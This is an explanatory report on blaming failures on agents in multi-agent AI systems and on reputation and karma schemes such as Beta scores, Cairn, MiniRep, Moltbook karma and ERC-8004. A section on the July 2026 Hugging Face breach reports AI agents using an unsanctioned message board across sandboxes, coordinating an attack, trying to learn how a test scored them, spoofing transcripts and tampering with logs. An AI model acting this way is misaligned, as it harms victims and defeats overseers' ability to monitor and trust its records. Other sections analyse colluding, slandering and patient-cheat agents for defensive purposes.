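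In general, if an agent causes a share s of the failures, there are n agents and the method is right with probability a, the agent's share of the charges is

a × s + (1 − a)(1 − s) / (n − 1)

On average, the ranking stays correct as long as a is greater than 1/n, which is 20% here. A business that knows the method's accuracy can also correct the distortion. In this example, it would subtract 12.5 from each agent's charges and divide by 0.375, which gives 60 and 10 again. This needs many failures. With only ten, the expected charges are 3.5 and about 1.6, so a careful agent could easily rank first by chance.

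Some evidence suggests that automated methods can, in practice, correctly rank agents by how often they cause failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, even though they were often wrong about individual failures.

The outcome is worse if the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose one of the four careful agents is a coordinator, and the method charges the coordinator whenever the method is wrong about another agent. The method is still right half the time, but the coordinator gets 50 charges and the worst agent gets about 31. The coordinator therefore ranks as worse than the worst agent, and more data would not correct this.

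A more accurate method does not always produce a better record. Suppose one agent causes 60 of 100 failures. A method that always blamed that agent would be right 60% of the time, but it would attribute all 100 failures to that agent and leave the others with perfect records. If the agent later improved, its record would not show it. A similar shortcut works fairly well on LongRCA Bench, where always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task is right 40.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the best method.

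Some failures are not any agent's fault, such as those caused by lost messages in Sharma's payment simulation. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. A method therefore needs to be able to report that no agent was responsible.

A business can detect such problems by having people check a random sample of the charges. At 27 minutes per log, checking 20 failures would take about nine hours. The sample would give only a rough estimate of accuracy, but it could show whether most of the false charges fall on one agent.

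### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a far larger attribution problem than any in these benchmarks. The company's reconstruction from its own records contained over a hundred times as many events as the average LongRCA Bench trace has steps, but it did not show which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

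OpenAI could link the actions to its models, and it says that one internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the incident. This attributes the incident to a model rather than to particular agents running it.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) used an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in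 the attack.

The investigators could therefore estimate how many agents took part and reconstruct the main events and a shared motive, which was to understand how the test scored its participants. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator described a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, such as whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted.

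Determining what each agent contributed is much harder. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt also reports attempts to tamper with logs. A transcript alone therefore did not prove what an agent had done.

The amount of material was also a problem. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, and three people working eight hours a day have 144 hours in six days. The investigators used AI systems to help. The archived post says the investigators had no strong reason to think these systems would try to undermine the investigation, but their help would be less reliable if they had a reason to protect the agents being investigated.

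Even perfect transcripts might not have settled individual responsibility. With about 700 participants, others could probably have replaced most single agents, so nearly all of them would be cleared under the but-for test. Dividing responsibility equally would give each agent about 0.14%, whether it had found a way in or only passed on a message. Attaching the record to the model avoids this problem but also counts against agents running on that model that used the board without joining the attack.

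The operator is also partly responsible. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes agents using shared infrastructure to communicate in unexpected ways as early as May, and causing an outage in early July. A benchmark label that identifies only one agent and one step cannot represent a company's failure to respond over several weeks.

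The cause may also be how OpenAI trained the model. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, the decisive error came before any of the 1,200 agents started work.

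## Turning outcomes into a score, and how scores are manipulated

After the business in the purchase case attributes its loss, it can combine this outcome with the agents' earlier ones. Suppose the checker already has 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones. If the business scored agents by their percentage of good outcomes, the checker would score 98% and rank below a new agent with a single good outcome, which would score 100%.

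### The Beta score

The Beta score solves this problem by adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones. A new agent starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.667 after one good outcome. The checker's score is 99/102, or 0.971, and one more bad outcome would lower it to 99/103, or 0.961. If all success rates seemed equally likely at the start, the score is the probability that the agent's next outcome will be good.

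The formula also works with fractions of an outcome. If the business divides the loss by Shapley value, it can count two-thirds of a bad outcome against the checker and one-sixth against each data agent. The checker's score is then 0.964.

A score of 0.5 can belong to a new agent or to one with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that separates the two cases. Agents use it to look up and rate tools, data sources and other agents. With each score, Cairn reports a confidence based on n, the amount of evidence:

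confidence = n / (n + 3)

published score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × ½

A single hostile rating lowers a new agent's published score only slightly. If the rating is zero, the agent's Beta score is 0.333, but its confidence is only 0.25, so its published score is 0.458.

### Forgetting old outcomes

The Beta score gives last year's outcomes the same weight as yesterday's. If an agent with 10,000 good outcomes and no bad ones started failing at every job, its score would fall below 0.9 only after 1,111 failures.

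A moving average reacts faster. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, update an agent's score after each job:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × result

The result lies between 0 and 1, and λ determines how slowly past outcomes lose weight. If λ is 0.9, a failure lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.882, and the agent needs 17 perfect jobs in a row to get back to 0.98. A higher λ makes the score steadier but slower to fall when an agent gets worse.

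Cairn instead halves the weight of each rating every three days, so even an inactive agent's score drifts back towards 0.5. This suits web services, which can break one day and work again the next, but it works badly for the purchase case, where the loss appears on day ten. By then, a favourable rating from the first day has about a tenth of its original weight. If the system dated the loss to the day of the order, the loss would also start at about a tenth of its full weight. If the system dated it to the day of discovery, it would count in full at first but fade to about a tenth after ten more days.

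Rapid forgetting also limits how high an agent's score can rise. With Cairn's settings, an agent that receives one perfect rating a day never scores above about 0.72, because its older ratings fade as fast as new ones arrive. The half-life should therefore depend on how quickly agents change and how long their outcomes take to appear.

### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

When a score depends on ratings from other agents, the system has to decide how much each rater should count. EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, gives more weight to raters who are themselves well rated:

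tᵢ = Σ cⱼᵢ tⱼ

Agent i's standing, tᵢ, is the sum of the standings tⱼ of the agents that rated it, each multiplied by cⱼᵢ, the share of agent j's trust that goes to agent i. Because each agent's standing depends on the others', the system starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values converge. The values add up to 1, so they rank the agents but do not estimate how often each one succeeds.

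*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule in which LLM agents rate one another's solutions. It weights each rating in proportion to eʳ, where r is the rater's reputation. If reputations run from 0 to 1, the most reputable rater counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least reputable.

Suppose an agent with standing 0.9 gives the checker a rating of 0.2, and two agents with standing 0.1 each give it 1.0. The result depends heavily on the rule:

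| Weight of each rating | Checker's score |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.73 |
| Proportional to eʳ, as in DRF | 0.58 |
| Proportional to the rater's standing | 0.35 |

Giving more weight to ratings from agents with high standing makes it harder for low-standing agents to distort scores, but it also gives a few established agents more control over everyone's reputation. This weighting assumes that agents that do good work also rate others honestly. A data agent might report accurate stock figures and still give its competitors unfairly low ratings.

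Small mistakes in such formulas can create odd incentives. Lou and colleagues intend agents with worse results to lose more reputation, but their printed formula subtracts an amount proportional to the agent's task score. With a reputation of 0.8 and a penalty coefficient of 0.5, an agent that scores 0.4 loses 0.16, one that scores 0.1 loses 0.04, and one that scores zero loses nothing. An agent that expects to fail would therefore keep the most reputation by scoring zero. Replacing the task score in the formula with one minus the task score would give the intended result.

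### Large losses and difficult tasks

All the scores so far treat a 9-dollar loss and a 900-dollar loss alike if the business records each as one bad outcome. Suppose one checker fails on 3 of 101 orders and each failure costs the business 10 dollars, while another fails on 1 of 101 and that failure costs 900 dollars. Their Beta scores are 0.961 and 0.981. The second checker scores better but costs the business about 9 dollars per order, compared with about 30 cents for the first.

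The business could count money instead of orders. If an ordinary order is worth 100 dollars, it could record the 900-dollar loss as nine bad outcomes, which would lower the original checker's score from 0.971 to 99/111, or 0.892. But one unlucky order could then outweigh months of good work. It seems better to publish both the share of orders that go wrong and the average loss per order, since buyers of cheap goods may care mostly about the first and buyers of expensive goods about the second.

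Difficulty distorts scores in a similar way. A checker that handles only routine orders may succeed 98% of the time, while one that gets the confusing orders succeeds 90%. If a typical checker succeeds on 99% of routine orders and 80% of confusing ones, the second checker is better despite its lower success rate. A score that ignores difficulty also gives agents a reason to refuse difficult work.

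One remedy is to compare each result with the average result on similar tasks. Another is to give several agents the same task, which makes their results directly comparable but means paying for the work more than once. The business could use this second method on a small sample of orders.

### A separate score for each kind of work

Because an agent can be good at one job and bad at another, *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, such as fixing bugs or checking software for security flaws. Each entry records who or what verified the result, because passing an automatic scan is weaker evidence than passing an expert's review.

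In their example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automatic scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging tasks, with 88% success, and 30 security audits, with 85% success according to expert reviewers. A single score would favour the first agent, but the security cards favour the second, and the system could refuse the first agent or require a larger deposit from it.

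Separate cards each contain less evidence than a combined one. If the checker's 100 outcomes were spread evenly over five kinds of orders, a typical card might have 19 good outcomes and 1 bad one. Another bad outcome would lower that card's Beta score from 0.909 to 0.870, about four times the drop in the combined score. With many narrow categories, most cards would be nearly empty, and agents could pick whichever label made them look best.

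Qi and colleagues keep one overall score and a separate moving average for each skill, and use both when assigning tasks. The overall score helps a new buyer judge an agent that has little history in the relevant skill. AgentReputation is still a design, with no measurements of whether its cards lead to better choices.

### Praise from colluding agents

If other agents supply the ratings, a group of them can agree to rate one another highly. Suppose 20 honest ratings of a bad data agent average 0.2. Five false ratings of 1.0 raise the average to 0.36, which is still low, but 30 raise it to 0.68.

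Chard and colleagues simulated collusion with Cairn's scoring method. In each interaction, an agent chose another agent, used it and rated it. Colluding agents answered correctly only for members of their own group, rated those members 1.0 and rated everyone else 0.0. When agents chose their partners at random, the scores exposed the group as long as its members were a minority, but detection broke down once they outnumbered the honest agents.

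Cairn's confidence formula therefore protects against a few false ratings but not against many, and one party can easily create a majority of raters through a Sybil attack, in which it uses many fake identities. When the raters were honest, the scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average.

### Slander and retaliation

Agents can also use bad ratings to harm competitors. In Cairn's simulation, slanderers rated every other agent 0.0. While slanderers were a minority, Cairn almost never classified an honest agent as bad, but as they approached half of all agents, it classified nearly every honest agent as bad. The change was sudden, so a system could appear to work well until shortly before it failed.

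Retaliation is more selective than slander. An agent that receives a bad rating can give one in return, and raters who expect this may stay silent about poor work. The slander test does not measure this effect, because slanderers rate everyone badly whatever others do. A marketplace can make retaliation harder by publishing both sides' ratings at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's. It can also base scores on recorded outcomes. If the checker's score depends on losses in the business's accounts, the checker cannot change it by threatening to rate the business badly.

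How agents use the scores also affects detection. Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a partner when some agents always gave wrong answers. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a system flags all of these agents and no others.

| How agents choose a partner | F1 score for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the partner's score is higher | 0.94 |
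| Only if the score and confidence exceed a threshold | 0.07 |

A strict threshold stops almost all dealings with low-rated or unknown agents, so the evidence that would expose the liars never accumulates. It would also leave an honest agent that has been slandered with no chance to earn better ratings. A business could send low-rated and unknown agents a few small jobs whose results it can easily check.

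### Good conduct before a cheat

A patient attacker can earn a good score honestly and misuse it later. In Cairn's simulation, some agents answered correctly for a while and then always gave wrong answers. Cairn detected 95% of them before the simulation ended, and the rest in a longer run.

A cheat that Cairn had flagged could later cheat again. Agents that chose partners by score mostly avoided it, so it received few new ratings and its old ones faded. Its score drifted back towards 0.5, other agents tried it again, and it cheated them before Cairn flagged it once more. A system could prevent this by letting serious bad outcomes fade more slowly than good ones, although an agent that has improved would then take longer to recover its score.

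*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a defence that can act before an agent's score falls. It combines answers from several agents working on the same problem. In one of its examples, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), while three malicious agents with good reputations give (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 0.9 and each honest one 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1.

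Before using an answer, MiniRep therefore measures how well it agrees with the others, uses a small language model to assess whether it looks correct, and checks for signs of manipulation. It gives a suspicious answer less weight even if the answer's author has an excellent record.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight combinations of patient attacks and corrupted agents on 100 programming tasks. In each case, they compared MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including the Beta score and EigenTrust. MiniRep solved one to three more tasks in five cases, the same number in two, and three fewer in one. The gains are small, partly because the other methods already solved 78 to 82 of the 100 tasks.

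In both tests, the attackers kept cheating after they first cheated, which produced more evidence against them. A single large cheat is harder to catch. Suppose a data agent completes 98 five-dollar jobs honestly and then steals 5,000 dollars. Its Beta score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the system weighted outcomes by money, the theft would count as 1,000 bad outcomes and lower the score to 0.09, but the victim would already have lost the money.

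The business can reduce this risk by keeping a separate card for large orders. The data agent would then have a score of 0.5 and no history for a 5,000-dollar order, whatever it had done on small ones. The business could require a deposit or check the figures itself until the agent had a record at that size.

### Agents that share a model

Several agents can distort a decision without colluding if they run on the same model. Suppose the business asks five data agents for a stock figure. Three run on one model and all report 400, while the other two, each on a different model, report 250. A simple vote gives 400, but counting the three agents as one gives 250.

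MiniRep limits the combined influence of agents that share a model, rather than treating their agreement as independent support. This requires knowing which model each agent uses. An operator can look this up for its own agents, but an outside supplier could lie about it. The limit is also a drawback when the shared model is the best one available, because the system then discounts several correct answers.

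The main experiments used ten agents, three of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack. Some attackers coordinated their answers, some built up trust first, and others introduced small errors into correct work. With four mixtures of models and four choices of which agents to corrupt, each set of tasks had 112 attacked versions. These are the average scores:

| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
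|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Identifying emotions (exact match) | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Identifying emotions (partial credit) | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

In mathematics, MiniRep did better than every other method in 84 of the 112 attacked versions. In the other tasks, it made little difference or did slightly worse. Its advantage in mathematics was almost the same without attackers, which suggests that much of it comes from choosing better answers generally rather than from stopping manipulation.

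These results compare complete systems, so they don't show how much the limit on shared models contributes. MiniRep also examines the current answers before combining them, which the other methods don't. Testing MiniRep with and without the limit would show whether the limit helps the business in the stock example.

### Karma on Moltbook

AI agents rarely use the rating system on Moltbook, a forum where they can vote on one another's posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the forum's first 40 days, and found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, while 99.1% of posts had no downvotes. Posts received fewer than one downvote for every hundred upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit.

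The agents' instructions seem to be the reason. Many agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it. The checklist included looking at new posts and perhaps commenting or writing one. Moltbook encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but this was never an explicit step in the checklist. A missing vote may therefore mean only that nothing prompted the agent to vote.

Many posts were also not meant for readers. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of posts in a somewhat longer period were commands for creating or registering digital tokens. These commands could explain some of the posts without upvotes. They are less likely to explain the lack of response to comments, since 83.7% of comments in Ayan's data were on ordinary conversational posts.

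Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) view karma more favourably in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. In a sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, they found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its follower count. They call karma a "robust indicator of agent-native trust" and suggest that agents choose to follow others that have proved reliable.

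The correlation does not support this conclusion. Squaring 0.43 gives 0.18, so a straight-line relationship with karma would account for less than a fifth of the variation in followers. More importantly, following an agent is different from trusting it with a task. An agent that appears often in the feed may gain both votes and followers, even if nobody has checked its advice.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 between karma and followers in a much larger dataset. This figure may also be misleading, because a few extreme accounts can hide a relationship among the rest. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts, while the median agent had one point. The two studies may also have included different kinds of agents.

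Chard and colleagues tested whether karma reflects quality. They had a language model rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The correlation between these ratings and karma was 0.02. Median karma was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for agents with high ratings. When a second model rated 3,306 of the comments, its ratings correlated strongly with the first model's, at 0.85.

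Karma on Moltbook is therefore a poor basis for choosing a data agent. Ting and colleagues' result supports only the claim that, in their sample, agents with more karma tended to have more followers. The language models' ratings are also limited because they measure how good a comment looks, and a convincing comment can still contain a wrong stock figure.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and has three parts:

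- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The owner can transfer this identity to someone else, so a buyer can acquire an agent's ratings along with it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback as a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime". The rater can link to evidence and can later revoke the rating, which stays visible but no longer counts.
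- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as running a task again or verifying a mathematical proof of the result.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which found how cheaply someone could fake a rating in this system, also measured how much the system was used on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The validation registry was not yet in use on any of them. The identity registries contained about 173,000 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service.

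| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This is a reasonable sign that one party controls the accounts, but strangers could also share a source. The lack of payments is more clear-cut. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever sent the kind of payment agents commonly use, so most of the others had probably never paid for the services they rated.

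The ratings are hard to compare. Some raters use a scale from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme rating can change the result completely. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single additional rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

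Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent this but would not stop ordinary false praise. To raise an average from m to a target T, an attacker needs about

n × (T − m) / (100 − T)

perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ones. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five more to reach 90. For the typical agent in the study, whose ratings were few, one was enough.

Under the standard, users must choose which raters to believe, and any more careful scoring is up to other services. The study recommends giving every label a fixed scale, limiting each rater's influence, using the median instead of the average, and tying feedback to a real payment or task. With a median, an attacker would have to supply about half the ratings to control the score. Requiring proof of payment would also make an attack more expensive, although two colluding agents can still pay each other.

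### Outcomes or opinions

Most of these systems, like Moltbook, record opinions, which are usually formed before a delayed loss could appear. Cairn asks for evidence from real use, but in its automatic version a small language model rates each tool call immediately after the call, based on an excerpt of the result. A loss that appears later affects the score only if someone submits another rating.

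MiniRep updates its records without knowing the correct answer, relying partly on agreement between agents. This works if most agents are right and make different mistakes. If both data agents reported the same wrong figure, their agreement could improve their reputations.

ERC-8004 can record outcomes because it lets raters enter almost any number. The business could enter −900 with the label "loss" and link to the order. But nobody has to verify the entry, and a careless reader might average it with ordinary ratings. For example, ten ratings of 95 and one entry of −900 average about 4.5, which is meaningless because it mixes ratings with money.

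AgentReputation comes closest to recording consequences. Its entries include a field for later disputes, reversals and penalties, so a loss discovered on day ten could change the assessment of work that passed on day one. To use this field correctly, a system has to replace the early result instead of adding the later one alongside it. Suppose a new checker has five good outcomes, and one of them turns out to have caused a loss. Adding a bad outcome gives a Beta score of 6/8, or 0.75. Replacing the good outcome with a bad one gives 5/7, or 0.71, which is the correct score for a checker that did five jobs and failed at one.

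## Karma as a credit that agents earn and spend

Karma can also be a credit rather than a score. Agents earn it by contributing something or yielding to others, and spend it to get things that others also want.

### KARMA and free-riding

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, users' computers, called peers, downloaded files directly from one another. Many peers took files without offering any. *KARMA* (Vishnumurthy, Chandrakumar and Sirer, 2003) cites studies in which 20–40% of Napster peers and almost 70% of Gnutella peers shared few files or none.

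In this design, each peer starts with a fixed amount of karma, spends karma on every file it downloads and earns karma for every file it supplies. A peer with too little karma has to supply files before it can download again, so over time peers must supply about as much as they download.

A peer that kept its own balance could simply increase it, and the designers did not want a central bank. Each peer therefore has a "bank-set", a group of other peers that all store its balance. A hash of the peer's identifier determines who belongs to the group, so a peer cannot pick its friends. A purchase works like this:

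1. The buyer signs a payment request and sends it to its own bank-set.
2. The buyer's bank-set deducts the amount and notifies the seller's bank-set.
3. The seller's bank-set credits the seller once a majority of the buyer's bank-set has confirmed the payment.
4. The seller sends the file in encrypted form. The buyer gets the key only if the seller gets a signed receipt.

A seller that takes the payment but sends nothing has no receipt to show, and its bank-set returns the karma.

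An attacker needs a majority in a bank-set to create false balances. Vishnumurthy and colleagues consider a network of a million peers with 64 members in each bank-set. An attacker that controls 10% of the peers would have about six members in a typical bank-set, and they put its chance of a majority in any of the million bank-sets at less than 6 in a million. *Scrivener*, a later design for sharing content, points out that this protection slows the network because each request requires cryptographic operations and extra messages.

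The average balance also changes as peers leave. Suppose 1,000 peers have 10 karma each, and 100 of them spend everything and leave. The other 900 now hold all 10,000, or about 11.1 each. Every few months, KARMA multiplies all balances by

ρ = (K_old × N_new) / (K_new × N_old)

Here K is the total karma and N is the number of active peers, each measured at the start (old) and end (new) of the period. In this example ρ is 0.9, which brings the average back to 10.

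The receipt proves that a file arrived, but not that it was the right one. A peer can offer a worthless file under a popular name and earn karma for it. Vishnumurthy and colleagues suggest identifying files partly by their content, so that users can choose the most common version, but even that version might be bad.

### Bidding for a shared resource

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies resources that, unlike files that peers can copy, only one agent can have at a time, such as the right of way at a road junction. Agents bid karma, and the highest bidder gets the resource and pays. Nobody can buy karma with money, so wealth gives no advantage.

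In one version the winner pays the loser directly. In another, the system collects the payment and shares it among all the agents, including the winner:

next balance = balance − payment + share

Suppose three agents have 10 credits each and bid 6, 4 and 2 for one slot. Agent A wins and pays 6, and each agent receives a share of 2. A now has 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 credits, while B and C have 12 each. If B and then C win the next two slots for 6 credits, everyone is back at 10:

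| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After A wins | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| After B wins | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| After C wins | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After the first round, A can bid at most 6, so B or C can outbid it. Taking the first slot makes it harder for A to get a later one.

This gives agents a reason to be honest about their needs. If the system asked each agent how urgent its request was, they would all claim the maximum. In a karma economy, an agent that exaggerates its urgency has less karma left for later bids. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as letting users "play against their future selves".

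Credits are worth only what they can obtain later, so an agent has to weigh the present slot against future ones. It chooses the bid b that maximises

−u × P(lose with bid b) + α × V

Here u is the agent's loss if it misses this slot, and V is the expected value of its future position, which depends on its next balance. The discount factor α, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one.

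Suppose an agent loses 1 point if it misses an ordinary slot now and 10 points if it misses an urgent one 20 rounds later. If α is 0.98, avoiding the later loss is worth about 6.7 points today, so an agent with enough credits for only one slot should skip the ordinary one. If α is 0.7, avoiding the later loss is worth less than 0.01 points today, so the agent should spend its credits now.

### What the equilibrium analysis assumes

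An agent's best bid depends on what the others bid. Elokda and colleagues prove that a karma economy has at least one stationary Nash equilibrium. In this state, no agent can do better by changing only its own bidding rule, and the distribution of balances stays the same from round to round. Their model assumes that:

- the population is so large that no single agent affects the distribution, and opponents are random and anonymous
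- each agent's urgency is independent of the other agents' urgency and of whether it won earlier slots
- agents value the future less than the present
- the total amount of karma stays constant.

It is unknown whether there is only one such equilibrium, or whether agents would learn to reach it. The assumption about urgency may also fail for software agents. An end-of-month stocktake could make many data agents urgent at once, and an agent that misses its slot today may have more work waiting tomorrow.

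In simulations with 200 agents and 1,000 encounters per agent, patient agents that followed the equilibrium were nearly as efficient as a planner who knows everyone's urgency, and they shared access much more evenly. Agents that cared only about the present bid all their karma. If winners gave karma directly to losers, all of it ended up with one agent at a time, and the results were no better than tossing a coin. Distributing that karma among all agents instead prevented this.

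Patient agents can also gain an advantage over impatient ones. When half the agents had an α of 0.99 and half had 0.7, the patient ones built up larger balances and won more often. A tax of 0.005 × balance², with the proceeds shared equally among all agents, evened this out. The tax takes 0.5 credits from an agent with 10 credits and 8 credits from an agent with 40.

### Whose needs matter more

Agents that are urgent more often do not get more of the resource. In one test, a tenth of the agents were urgent half the time, and the rest were urgent a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent agents won 43.6% of their encounters, while the others won 50.7%. If a planner had always served the more urgent agent, the frequently urgent agents would have won 68%.

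This protects other agents from one that treats everything as urgent, but it also gives no extra access to an agent whose work really is more important. Bids show which of its own requests an agent cares about most, but not how its needs compare with those of other agents.

A company may want to make that comparison. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google divides several hundred thousand chips for training AI models among its teams. The paper criticises an earlier system, also called Karma, that gives priority to whoever has used the least. That system has no bids and treats all requests as equally valuable, so a trivial job can go ahead of an important one if the team with the important job has used more chips.

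Google's teams bid credits through an automated bidder, at prices that change about once a minute. Administrators hand out the credits according to each team's importance to the company, not as a reward for giving way, and can create more for one team without taking any from the others. This suits a company with agreed priorities, but it would suit agents from competing companies less well because they would first have to agree on an administrator.

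### Results on roads and with people

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applies a karma economy to rush-hour traffic. It models 9,000 commuters who pass through a bottleneck with a capacity of 60 cars a minute. A fifth of this capacity is in a fast lane that has no queue. Commuters choose when to leave and how much karma to bid for the fast lane. At the end of each day, the system shares out the karma it has collected.

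In the main test, a fifth of each commuter's days were urgent, meaning that delays mattered six times as much as on other days. Compared with no policy, karma reduced the average queuing delay by about 20% and the average urgency-weighted delay by about 30%. The best possible toll on the fast lane achieved almost the same reductions.

The two policies differed when a fifth of the commuters had high incomes and valued their time six times as much as the rest. With the toll, these commuters filled the fast lane and everyone else queued for 37 minutes on average. With karma, both groups had equal access to the fast lane.

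How the system shares out karma payments also matters. Giving people who travelled early or late up to four times as much karma reduced the average delay by 36% and the travel cost by 16% compared with the toll. In another test, some commuters wanted to travel before the rush and never needed to bid, so they would have accumulated nearly all the karma. Capping balances at three times the average prevented this.

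All these figures come from calculations that assume commuters bid optimally, not from a trial on a real road. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports that real people bid less well in an experiment with 400 online participants. The participants played 50 rounds in 20 groups of 20, and each started with 9 karma and could hold at most 18. In each round, the computer paired them at random and gave them ten seconds to bid.

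In half the groups, winning was worth 5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise. In the others, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Participants in half the groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, while the rest could bid only zero or half their balance. Higher scores earned more money, and participants who did not drop out received $9.61 on average.

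About 90% of participants scored more than they could have expected if chance had decided every round, and most of the others had dropped out. The median gain was modest, at about 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. If the more urgent person had always won, average scores would have been 33% higher than chance in the 5-point groups and 50% higher in the 9-point groups.

The most common mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Participants whose bids differed from the equilibrium by an average of one credit still did nearly as well as the theory predicts, and those who were off by three or four still gained something. None of these studies used LLM agents, so it is unclear whether they would save their credits or overbid as people did.

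Food banks in the United States already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and the system redistributes the spent shares every day. According to Elokda and colleagues, the system has increased participation and helped donations move more freely.

### Newcomers and extra accounts

A karma economy needs a rule for newcomers. If they start with 10 credits, agent A in the example could leave with 6 and return under a new name with 10. If they start with none, an honest newcomer has to wait four rounds before it can bid 6, because four agents share each payment of 6 and it earns only 1.5 credits a round.

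Sharing payments equally also rewards anyone with extra accounts, since each account receives a share even if it never bids. KARMA makes every new peer solve a puzzle, which slows the creation of false identities but doesn't stop it.

### Credits and records of harm

Attribution is trivial in a karma economy because the system that allocates a slot already has a record of which agent got it. But the agent's karma balance doesn't show what happened after the agent got the slot.

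Suppose agents A and B in the bidding example are the two data agents from the purchase case, C is the checker, and the slot is time on a fast computer. A wins the slot. The checker has to make do with a quicker check, and passes both wrong figures. The table compares the balances after this round with each agent's Shapley share of the loss that the business discovers ten days later:

| Agent | Credits | Share of the loss |
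|---|---|---|
| Data agent A | 6 | $150 |
| Data agent B | 12 | $150 |
| Checker | 12 | $600 |

The checker has the largest share of the loss, but no agent has more credits. It earned 2 credits for going without the computer time it needed. If all three agents had done their work correctly, their balances would have been the same.

The business could fine agents in credits for the losses they cause, but it would then face the usual difficulties of attributing those losses. Fines would also conflict with the sharing rule. If the checker paid a fine of 6 credits and the system shared it equally, each data agent would gain 2 credits from a loss it had helped to cause. The checker would get 2 back immediately and could earn the other 4 by letting other agents win two slots, without improving its checks.

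It therefore seems better to keep the two accounts separate. The business can use credits to decide which agent gets the next slot, and the record of losses to decide whether the checker should keep checking orders.

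## How other agents' responses to a record change behaviour

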